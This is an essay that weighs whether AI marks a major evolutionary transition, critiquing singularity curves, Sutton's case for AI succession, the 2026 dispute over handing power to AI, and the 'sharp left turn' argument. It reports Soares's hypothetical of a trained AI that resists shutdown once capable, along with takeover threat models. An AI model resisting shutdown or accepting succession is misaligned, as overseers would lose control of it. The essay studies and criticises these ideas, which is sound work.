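The origin of the complex cell changed both how information is passed on and what counts as an individual, while the origin of the genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, changed only how information is handled. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* says that language, too, changed only how information is handled, and concludes that the list of major transitions mixes events with different causes. Herron (2020), in *What are the major transitions?*, proposes removing the genetic code and language from the list and adding neglected cases in which new individuals formed.

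Szathmáry calls the mixture "a feature rather than a bug". He argues that anything that evolves must both multiply and inherit, so a theory of major changes in evolution should cover both. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) write in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a special journal issue, that the two often occur together but not always.

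Szathmáry's defence gives a good reason to study both mergers of independent reproducers and new media of inheritance, but not to apply conclusions about one to the other. Reproducers that merge survive as parts of the new whole, whereas a new medium of inheritance has no standard effect on the older one. Genes kept their role after language appeared, but RNA lost part of its role to DNA.

AI fits the list reasonably well as a change in how information is transmitted. A trained model stores skills as numerical settings, which have far more than enough possible combinations for unlimited heredity. Writing already stored knowledge outside the brain, but a student needs years to turn a textbook into a skill, while a model's working skills can be copied as quickly as a file. But writing, printing and earlier computers also changed how people transmit information, and neither version of the list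 includes them. Anyone who adds AI has to explain why those should stay off, and the ability to copy working skills is probably the best available explanation.

AI does not currently qualify as a transition in individuality, which requires units that once reproduced separately and now reproduce only together. AI models have never reproduced without people, and people still have children without AI. Merging two models, which Gilestro compared to sex, produces a new combination but not a new level of organisation, and Szathmáry removed sex from the list of major transitions for much the same reason. A company can copy a whole team of AI agents at once, but it can still copy each agent separately. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests that children could one day inherit AI devices along with their parents' genes, and that person and device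 could eventually reproduce as one. AI could also evolve without forming a new individual, and in 2026 Szathmáry, Müller and Steels warned about AI systems that evolve.

### Whether human society is in transition

Some researchers, including Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine, think people are becoming parts of societies much as cells became parts of bodies. Waring and Wood argue in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. They add that the important cultural adaptations, such as health care and food production, belong to groups. If so, the unit that adapts is shifting from the person to the group.

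Their case begins with speed. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (2025), they adapt a formula from animal breeding:

change in a trait per year = *h*² × *S* / *G*

*h*² is the share of the trait's variation that is inherited, *S* is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the population average, and *G* is the length of a generation in years. Suppose *S* is the same for genes and culture, but *h*² is 0.4 for genes and 0.1 for culture. If a generation is 25 years for genes and one year for culture, culture still changes the trait about six times as fast.

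Waring and Wood note that stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, which suggests that genes at first limited what early humans could learn. Later, culture began to shape genes, as when dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults. They argue that culture now often solves problems before genes can respond. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the example of glasses and eye surgery, which correct defects that natural selection might once have reduced. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies, and slightly raise the chance that a daughter born this way will need one herself.

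Waring and Wood argue that groups matter more than individuals, pointing out that early farmers were less healthy than the people before them, yet organised farming states spread across most of the world. They also see falling birth rates as perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is overriding genetic inheritance. The decline does show that culture can work against genetic reproduction, but it is weaker evidence for the rise of the group, because a society that shrinks with each generation is not obviously better at competing with others.

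Waring and Wood also propose two measures of the transition. One is the share of differences in reproductive success that lies between groups instead of within them. The other compares culture with genes as explanations of how people differ:

cultural share = variation explained by culture / (variation explained by culture + variation explained by genes)

If culture explains 30% of the variation in a trait and genes explain 20%, the cultural share is 0.6. Both measures should start near 0 and approach 1. Waring and Wood do not calculate either for humanity as a whole. They think people have recently entered the stage in which culture pre-empts genetic adaptation, but concede that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in human traits.

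The cultural share is flawed because it measures differences between people, not what people depend on. If every child in a country receives the same vaccine, the vaccine explains none of the remaining differences in their health, and genes may explain more of them than before. The cultural share could therefore fall even as people come to depend more on culture.

Critics have focused on the claim about groups. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that a transition in individuality requires wholes that reproduce, and that societies typically do not reproduce. Societies persist, grow and borrow one another's laws. A few have left something like offspring, as ancient Greek cities did when they founded colonies, but most societies do not spread this way. People now depend on one another for food and technology, but Nejad Kourki points out that parts can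 be inseparable without the whole being able to reproduce.

Nejad Kourki builds on objections by the biologist Daniel McShea. McShea argues that people belong to many overlapping groups, whereas a cell belongs to one body. Human specialisation is also mostly behavioural and mostly reversible, so an accountant can become a nurse, but a nerve cell does not become a liver cell. He also finds little sign that people have become simpler as societies have grown, as mitochondria did when they lost most of their genes. Waring and Wood had partly anticipated these objections. They hold that it doesn't matter if groups overlap or people can leave them, as long as the groups affect who survives and reproduces. Their reply addresses membership but doesn't make clear what it would mean for a group to have offspring.

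The claim about inheritance has more support, though genes have not stopped evolving. Fogarty and Otto (2024) note in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that much recent genetic change in humans is linked to cultural practices such as farming and medicine. Culture therefore redirects genetic evolution as well as pre-empting it. Kasser, Lala and colleagues say in *Not by selection alone* that unclear definitions often lead people to think the evidence for genes and culture evolving together is limited to a few examples, such as milk digestion.

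Researchers who believe in a human transition also disagree about when it happened. The proposals that Carmel and colleagues introduce include dating it to the emergence of tribes with distinct cultures, perhaps as early as two million years ago, to the beginning of farming, or to a future union with AI. Yohay Carmel's *Human societal development* examines the past 12,000 years for growth in population, specialisation and mutual dependence. According to Nejad Kourki, Carmel finds six transitions in that period but no specialised reproduction. Dates that differ by two million years suggest that the criteria are too loose for people to identify a transition while living through it.

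### What the list can predict

The list includes only transitions that succeeded, which limits its value for forecasting. Even if every transition involved a division of labour, most groups that divide labour might never complete a transition. To find out, biologists would have to count the failed attempts too. Szathmáry reports that multicellular life arose more than twenty times but produced its most spectacular forms only in plants, animals and fungi, a success rate of about one in seven at best. The true rate is probably lower, because lineages that formed clumps of cells and then died out would have left few traces.

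West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, likewise warn that not all cooperative groups are on their way to a transition. Szathmáry is more confident. He accepts that nobody can tell in advance whether a transition will be major or limited, but he considers a population "definitely on its way" once independent reproducers join, benefit from working together and acquire a new feature of inheritance. The list of major transitions cannot justify his confidence, because it leaves out unions that began this way and fell apart.

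Hindsight also affects which events people notice. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, warn against choosing transitions because they strike humans as important, a risk that applies to AI as much as to language. They add that a change spreads because of its benefits at the time, not because of what it later makes possible. Chromosomes later helped build complex bodies, for instance, but they may have spread because joined genes copy themselves at the same time and so compete less.

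Fossils could correct some of this bias, but Currie finds in *Mass Extinctions as Major Transitions* that research on transitions makes surprisingly little use of them. *Early evolution without a tree of life* places half of the 1995 list in early evolution, which left few fossils. Adding Herron's neglected cases would enlarge the sample, and adding failed unions would improve it further, if biologists could find them.

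We therefore can't use the list to estimate how likely people and AI are to merge, or how likely either is to displace the other. But the history of the mitochondrion suggests what to watch for. Its ancestors lost their independence, including control over their own copying, as the genes they needed moved to the host cell's nucleus. The comparable signs in people would be losing the ability to raise and educate children without AI, or to decide which AI systems to copy and which to stop.

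## Schemes that make AI the next age of the universe

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry ended their list with language, but other writers have drawn up longer series, from the first matter in the universe to intelligent machines. Some add that history has sped up along a measurable curve, that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably take over from ordinary humans, and that this would be progress. The curve probably reflects how people choose historical events more than history itself. The case for inevitability is better, but it rests on a doubtful assumption about intelligence and power. Even a correct forecast could not show by itself that the outcome would be good.

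### Three ways to divide history

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil divided history into six epochs according to what stores information. He placed the present in the fourth epoch and expected the fifth to begin with the Singularity, a period of change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly. He dated the Singularity to 2045.

The physicist Max Tegmark asked instead, in *Life 3.0* (2017), how much of itself a living thing can redesign. He called its body its hardware, and its knowledge and skills its software. A bacterium can redesign neither. People can learn a language or a trade, but they can change their bodies only slightly, for instance with a pacemaker. Tegmark estimated that the connections in a human brain store about 100 terabytes of information, roughly 100,000 times as much as human DNA, so most of what an adult knows cannot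 have come from genes.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He described four stages of the universe to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). In his scheme, living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, and AI begins an age in which intelligent beings are designed.

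| Scheme | Stage | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules hold information |
| Kurzweil | 2. Biology | DNA holds information |
| Kurzweil | 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells hold information |
| Kurzweil | 4. Technology | Hardware and software hold information |
| Kurzweil | 5. Merger | People combine their intelligence with machines |
| Kurzweil | 6. The universe wakes up | Intelligence spreads through matter and energy everywhere |
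| Tegmark | Life 1.0 | Evolution shapes both hardware and software |
| Tegmark | Life 2.0 | Evolution shapes hardware, but individuals learn much of their software |
| Tegmark | Life 3.0 | Individuals can redesign both |
| Sutton | Dust | Matter has not yet gathered into stars |
| Sutton | Stars | Stars form and produce planets |
| Sutton | Life | Living things replicate |
| Sutton | Design | Intelligent beings design other intelligent beings |

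These schemes differ on what happens to people. Kurzweil expected people and machines to merge. Tegmark's third stage could consist of AI systems or of people who have learned to rebuild their bodies. Sutton puts people in the same stage as bacteria and designed beings in the next, though he too thinks augmented humans might be among the successors.

As with the major transitions, a new stage does not have to end an older one. In *Biological and Social Phases of Big History and Universal Evolution* (2025), Grinin, Markov and Korotayev stress that new mechanisms of evolution do not cancel the earlier ones, so people in complex societies still have biological limits.

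The choice of criterion also determines where AI comes in the series. Qi (2026), in *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, uses only three stages (DNA, human language and AI) because he looks at what carries the most complex information. He includes AI because it makes practical know-how copyable, which is close to the best case for adding it to the list of major transitions. But a writer who already believes AI matters can easily find a criterion that makes it the next stage.

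Sutton's contrast between replication and design fits today's AI poorly. He says that people can copy replicated things without really understanding them, whereas they understand what they design and can therefore change it. Engineers design the procedure that trains a model, but the training sets billions of numbers, and researchers understand only part of what those numbers do. They can still copy the finished model exactly, so by Sutton's definition it is at least partly a replicated thing. He considers current language models a dead end and expects future systems to learn from experience, but those systems would also acquire most of their abilities by learning.

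In the same interview, Sutton imagined an AI that sends out copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned. He warned that the returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the original. This scheme involves replication and horizontal transmission, as in biology, so even an age of design could include a good deal of evolution.

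### The curve that ends in 2029

Kurzweil supported his epochs with graphs of major events, or milestones, which come closer and closer together towards the present. One graph used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis that runs from the first stars to the internet. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found a simple formula for it. He took the gap between each milestone and the next, divided one year by that gap to get a rate, and looked for the curve that fitted best:

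*y* = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

Here *t* is the year and *y* is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives one milestone every 97 years in 1829, one every 10 years in 2009 and two a year in 2028. At 2029, a point mathematicians call a singularity, the formula divides by zero and the rate has no finite value.

Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev points out that the curve is hyperbolic. An exponential rate doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. A hyperbolic rate becomes infinite on a particular date and doubles whenever the time left until then halves, so the doublings come faster and faster.

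The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Korotayev still has complaints about how Modis chose, described and dated the milestones, and at first he doubted the whole exercise. He changed his mind after analysing a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's work. The two men had no sources in common, yet Panov's list produced almost the same curve, with an end date of 2027.

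The lists have little in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, and Panov includes neither. Korotayev thinks such different lists could hardly give the same curve unless it described something real. But the curves could also agree because the list-makers share a habit of picking a few events from each scale of time (billions, millions, thousands and hundreds of years ago), which produces roughly this curve whichever events they pick.

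The close fit is also partly built into the method. Korotayev calculates the rate at each milestone from the gap to the next one, and that gap cannot be longer than the time left before the list ends. Recent milestones must therefore have short gaps after them, while old ones can have enormous gaps. When the dates range from ten billion years ago to five years ago, this restriction alone pushes the points towards a hyperbola. A list of evenly spaced events would not fit, so the result does show that Modis and Panov spaced their events unevenly, but not that history sped up.

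The milestones could be unevenly spaced because people forget less important events as time passes, which would make recent history look crowded even if change had always come at the same pace. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls being told that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and wondering whether people a thousand years from now would know what either of them was. He argues, however, that people remember the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important.

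His reply defends the forecasts, but if six milestones determine the result, most of the history, including the origins of stars and life, adds almost nothing to it. The result also still depends on which milestones are chosen. Modis drew on several earlier lists and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but 25 of his 128 candidate milestones came from ChatGPT. A language model learns from what people have written, so it probably shares their bias towards recent events.

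The curve also gives testable predictions. Under the formula, each gap between milestones is a little under half of the time left until 2029. Starting from 1995, Modis's date for the internet, the formula puts the next milestones at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Modis counts only one since 1995, the emergence of AI in 2023. The count depends heavily on who makes it, since somebody else could reach four by counting several advances in AI separately.

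End dates calculated from such curves vary too. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, 23 years before Korotayev's result for nearly the same events. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had followed a hyperbola for almost two thousand years, and that the curve would become infinite on 13 November 2026. In Korotayev's rounded version, 215,000 divided by the number of years left until 2027 gives the population in millions. For 1970 it gives 3.8 billion, close to the actual 3.7 billion. Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, and for 2020 the formula gives about 31 billion, four times the actual number.

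Korotayev therefore interprets 2029 as a sign that acceleration will give way to a long slowdown, which he thinks had already begun when he was writing. Modis prefers a bell-shaped curve, in which each new milestone eventually adds less complexity than the one before. His forecasting record is mixed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020), he pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and none had appeared. But his own curve put the next one in about 2033, ten years later than the date he now gives for AI. He has since refitted the curve and expects the following milestone in 2050 to 2052.

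A slowdown is not certain either. World population followed a hyperbola because more people produced more inventions, which allowed more people to survive. This loop weakened once prosperous families began having fewer children. AI could restart it if machines did the inventing, because companies can add computers much faster than people can raise children. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on what AI can do, and the dates of events such as the first mammals and the fall of Rome don't help us judge it.

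### Sutton's case that succession is inevitable

Sutton's argument for succession, the passing of most power and resources to AI or to AI-augmented humans, does not need a curve. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
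4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step is true today, but countries have restrained some technologies without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to give up because it is far more profitable and has military uses, but only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and governments can regulate them. Sutton argues from the lack of a central authority, but it is also partly an outcome he recommends. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid centralised control of AI that is based on fear.

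The second step matters less than it seems to. Developers have built very capable systems without fully understanding them, and could conceivably build superintelligent ones the same way. If they did, succession would be no less likely, but people would have less influence over what succeeded them.

On the third step, results in Go suggest that human ability is not a natural limit. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo could beat any human player, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton added that AlphaZero had improved by learning from its own games instead of human ones. Going past the human level in everything is still partly a choice for developers. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so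 the proposal is weak evidence that anyone will stop.

Sutton gave no evidence for the last step, and Patel accepted it along with the others. Among people, the link between intelligence and power is modest. A 2007 review of long-term studies, by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze, found a correlation of a little over 0.2 between measured intelligence and income, so intelligence accounted for about 5% of the variation in income. But the gap between people and a superintelligence could be far wider than any gap among people. Human power over chimpanzees is a closer comparison and favours Sutton, although chimpanzees never had the control over humans that people have over AI systems, which they build, train and run on equipment they own.

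In the interview, Sutton endorsed a definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. That ability also depends on money, legal rights, machinery and the cooperation of others, all of which people can currently withhold from an AI system. The system's goals matter too. A brilliant system whose only goal was to finish a proof might have little use for a government, though extra resources would help with many goals.

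Power could also pass to AI because people hand it over. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known online as "roon", who argues that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that embraced machines, and that organisations therefore end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology. If this is right, competition between institutions could reduce human influence even if no AI ever sought power. That makes the fourth step more plausible, but it would happen because institutions found AI useful, and laws and customers can affect what is useful.

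"Inevitable" is therefore too strong. If each step had a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. Sutton's conclusion is also broad enough to cover both a world that machines run by themselves and one in which people with better tools hold most of the power. The second would continue a long history of people gaining power through technology, so calling it succession makes it sound newer than it is.

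### Whether the next stage would be better

Sutton thinks people should welcome succession. He told Patel that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He asked listeners to set aside their human perspective and take the point of view of the universe, in which the move from replication to design is a major advance. In his view, people can choose to regard AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. He considers humanity's record poor, and he warned against feeling that people deserve to control the future because they were here first.

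Patel answered that kinship doesn't guarantee anything. The Nazis were human, and nobody would calmly hand the future to a generation of Nazis just because they were descendants. Sutton had also remarked that people who dislike the present should be open to change. Patel replied that someone living under the Russian tsar could reasonably have wanted change and still have asked what kind was on offer before supporting the Bolsheviks. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether everyone could agree on any values. Patel thought not, but said that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education.

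Sutton added that change should be voluntary, which he called a very important point, but this fits awkwardly with the rest of his case. If succession will happen whatever people want, their consent makes no difference. And if no organisation can speak for humanity, as he argues in his first step, nobody can consent on everyone's behalf. A few companies could start the process, and everyone else would have to accept the result.

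His appeal to the point of view of the universe has a similar gap, because the universe has no preference about whether replicated or designed beings inhabit it. One can instead take an impartial view that counts every being's welfare equally. But then the value of succession depends on whether the new beings could be happy or suffer and on what happened to the old ones, and knowing that the new beings were designed would not tell us either.

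The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley addressed the general form of this reasoning in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893. Huxley had publicly defended Darwin's theory for more than thirty years, but he rejected evolution as a moral guide. He argued that evolution may explain how kindness and cruelty arose but gives no reason to prefer one to the other, because the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does.

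Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He said that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that moral progress depends on "combating" the process that produced us, through laws and customs that protect people whom unrestrained competition would destroy. Critics objected that human morality is itself a product of evolution. Huxley accepted this in an introduction he added the following year, where he compared society to a garden. A gardener is part of nature too, but must work constantly to keep weeds from overrunning the garden.

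Someone could accept all of Huxley's argument and still welcome AI successors on the grounds that they would be wiser or happier than people. But that person would have to argue that they would be, since coming next in a series is not evidence of wisdom or happiness.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 this question became a public quarrel among AI companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that Ball thought people accepted this future because it seemed inevitable, even if they did not think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who fits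 that account. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other possible result of it.

Beliefs of this kind can be partly self-fulfilling. Star formation did not depend on what anyone believed, but superintelligence will arrive only if people build it, and engineers who are sure they cannot stop have little reason to try stopping.

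*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She wrote that supporters of this view compare it to the case for self-driving cars, which is that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Mills contrasted the view with remarks by two rivals, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future.

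Mills also collected earlier statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei told *The New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

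Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, *Newsweek*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He said he opposes letting AI govern people but often supports letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to a follow-up report (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its reporting.

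The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. Both can be right, because most of the earlier remarks concern particular uses of AI, not government in general. The economy in his 2024 essay is the hardest to classify, since deciding who receives what is a large part of governing, but Amodei presented it as one possibility rather than a plan.

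The distinction between tasks and government is clear for a single car but becomes less so as AI takes on more tasks. If AI systems ran the banks, wrote the first drafts of laws and advised every minister, elected politicians could keep their formal powers but understand little of what they approved. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

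Amodei would keep meaningful human supervision over the use of AI to build new AI, because otherwise capabilities could grow faster than people can control them. This limit is sensible, since whoever shapes the next generation of machines also decides what it inherits. Altman has publicly taken a similar position, calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable way to prevent one. He thinks the known alternatives are either worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligence.

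## Culture overtaking genes as a precedent for AI overtaking people

People 100,000 years ago had bodies and brains much like ours, but they had no farms, writing or engines. Most of the difference comes from culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Some people who worry about AI treat this as a precedent. They argue that AI abilities could jump as human abilities did, and that AI systems may escape their makers' aims, much as people who use contraception have escaped the pressure to reproduce. The argument for a jump depends on a feature of human history that AI training mostly lacks, although AI systems that help to build their successors could cause a different kind of jump. The comparison with contraception shows that training can produce aims that developers did not intend, but not how likely that is.

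### How much faster culture changes than genes

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, tested the common assumption that culture evolves faster than genes do. He collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads and the thickness of pots, mostly from North America. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the body measurements of wild and fossil animals. The unit for both was the darwin:

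rate = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. A rate of one darwin means that a trait grows or shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years.

Averaging these rates would be misleading, because both artefacts and animals seem to change faster when measured over short intervals. Over long intervals, increases and decreases partly cancel out. This helps explain why recent history looks faster than ancient history, since archaeologists usually have to measure older changes over longer intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two lines at the same interval.

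| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Over 1,000 years, culture changed nearly six times as fast as biology. Many of the animals had much shorter generations than people do. When Perreault calculated change per generation instead, assuming a human generation of 20 years, culture changed faster over every interval, and his fitted lines imply that it changed roughly 40 times as fast.

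These figures probably understate the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists often cannot tell rapid change from the arrival of a new population. They also measure the size of objects, not what people could do with them. For example, arrowheads may stay the same length until their owners buy guns. Perreault left open whether his results extend to institutions or information technology.

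Culture has also changed little for long periods. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes bursts of invention in prehistory separated by long stretches of little change, and notes that researchers often attribute the bursts to shifts in the environment or to new mental abilities. If new mental abilities caused some of the bursts, genes contributed more to humans' rapid advance than the usual account suggests.

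### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument from this history to AI is in Soares (2022), *A central AI alignment problem*. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. He expects that some AI system will eventually become so good at tasks far outside its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His argument has three main premises:

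1. In the only known case of general intelligence developing, abilities rose abruptly. Natural selection never bred people for building rockets, yet they reached the Moon.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that learns those lessons improves at almost everything.
3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards human ones, so good behaviour learned in training may fail when abilities leap.

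Soares imagines a company that trains its system, inside games, to let certain characters remove it. The training seems to work until the system becomes much more capable, recognises that it cannot achieve its goals if somebody switches it off, and starts to resist. He does not assume that the system redesigns itself, because people outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

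He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, returned to the comparison in online material accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they point out that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. They infer that a modest increase can cross a threshold, just as adding a little uranium can make a dying nuclear reaction run away.

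Size alone is a poor guide to where such a threshold might be. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. This is equal to about four chimpanzee-to-human increases in a row, but no jump like the human one followed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start. Their case for human extinction requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, with or without a jump and however long that takes.

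### Pope's arithmetic

The AI researcher Quintin Pope agrees that human abilities jumped, but he argues that the cause does not apply to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he writes that animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation. Once people could pass on some of what they learned, the results of this fast process began to accumulate.

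Pope estimates the effect by assuming that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates per person

Natural selection updates genes once per generation. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

This ratio is far larger than Perreault's because Pope counts steps of learning, not changes in finished objects. He also assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection. If a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, the ratio would fall to about 120. He also contrasts people with other animals a little too sharply, since chimpanzees learn from one another how to crack nuts. But his main point still holds, because our ancestors lost an enormous amount of learning with every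 death.

AI developers waste much less. They use most of their computing on one large training run that changes the model itself, rather than training millions of short-lived systems and deleting them to keep only a slightly better design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4's design as it did on the final run. Researchers have tried putting a fast learning process inside a slower one, but with little benefit. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

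Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the same waste. Pope replies that each leading model uses much more computing than the one before. If each used ten times as much, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would add little.

berglund (2020), in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*, had made a similar case, arguing that AI would need its own change in how improvement happens, such as rewriting its code or coordinating with other AI systems. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), the complaint is that Pope explains how people transmit ideas but neglects how they select good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense.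 On this view AI abilities could still jump when AI systems acquire the same judgement, even if no learning is going to waste now.

The essay found little of this combination in the AI systems then available to the public. The combination has since become much more plausible in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. A day later, the proof was in a form that a computer could check. AI judgement is harder to assess in law or military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

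### The argument from contraception

Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for how well an individual spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, sets out the usual argument before disputing it:

1. Evolution optimised people for genetic fitness.
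2. People do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness, as their use of contraception shows.
3. Therefore, if developers optimise an AI for something such as human values, they should not expect the AI to pursue it.

Sotala considers the first premise technically incorrect and the second misleading. Natural selection spreads traits that happen to help reproduction, such as a liking for sweet food, and people still have those traits.

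Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the book's online material, that technology keeps widening the gap between what people like and what spreads their genes. Sperm banks have to pay donors, and births per woman have fallen in every region of the world since 1950. They imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents all illness and leaves the child's personality intact. They expect nearly all parents would eventually want it. An AI that valued kindness the way people value genetic fitness might invent a substitute that no human would recognise as kindness.

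The imagined treatment is weaker evidence than contraception. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that natural selection favours traits, not the molecule that encodes them. Animals do not fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA, although doing so would take few resources. If children inherited the same traits through a different molecule, evolution could continue as before. But contraception reduces the number of descendants, whatever molecule they inherit.

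Soares separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest claim is that people regularly give up fitness for other things. Evolutionary psychologists have accepted this since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people have specific drives for food, mates and kin rather than a general drive for fitness. The stronger claim is that an AI which valued goodness as loosely as people value fitness would create a bad future. This claim also assumes that a small mismatch becomes a large one when a system has much more power to achieve its goals.

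The philosopher Joe Carlsmith largely grants the premise for AI systems that work single-mindedly towards long-term goals. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he argues that developers should build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. Such systems could be safe despite having strange motives, just as image-recognition software can be useful despite making mistakes no person would make. He adds that relying on this in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

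### Whether people are an evolutionary success

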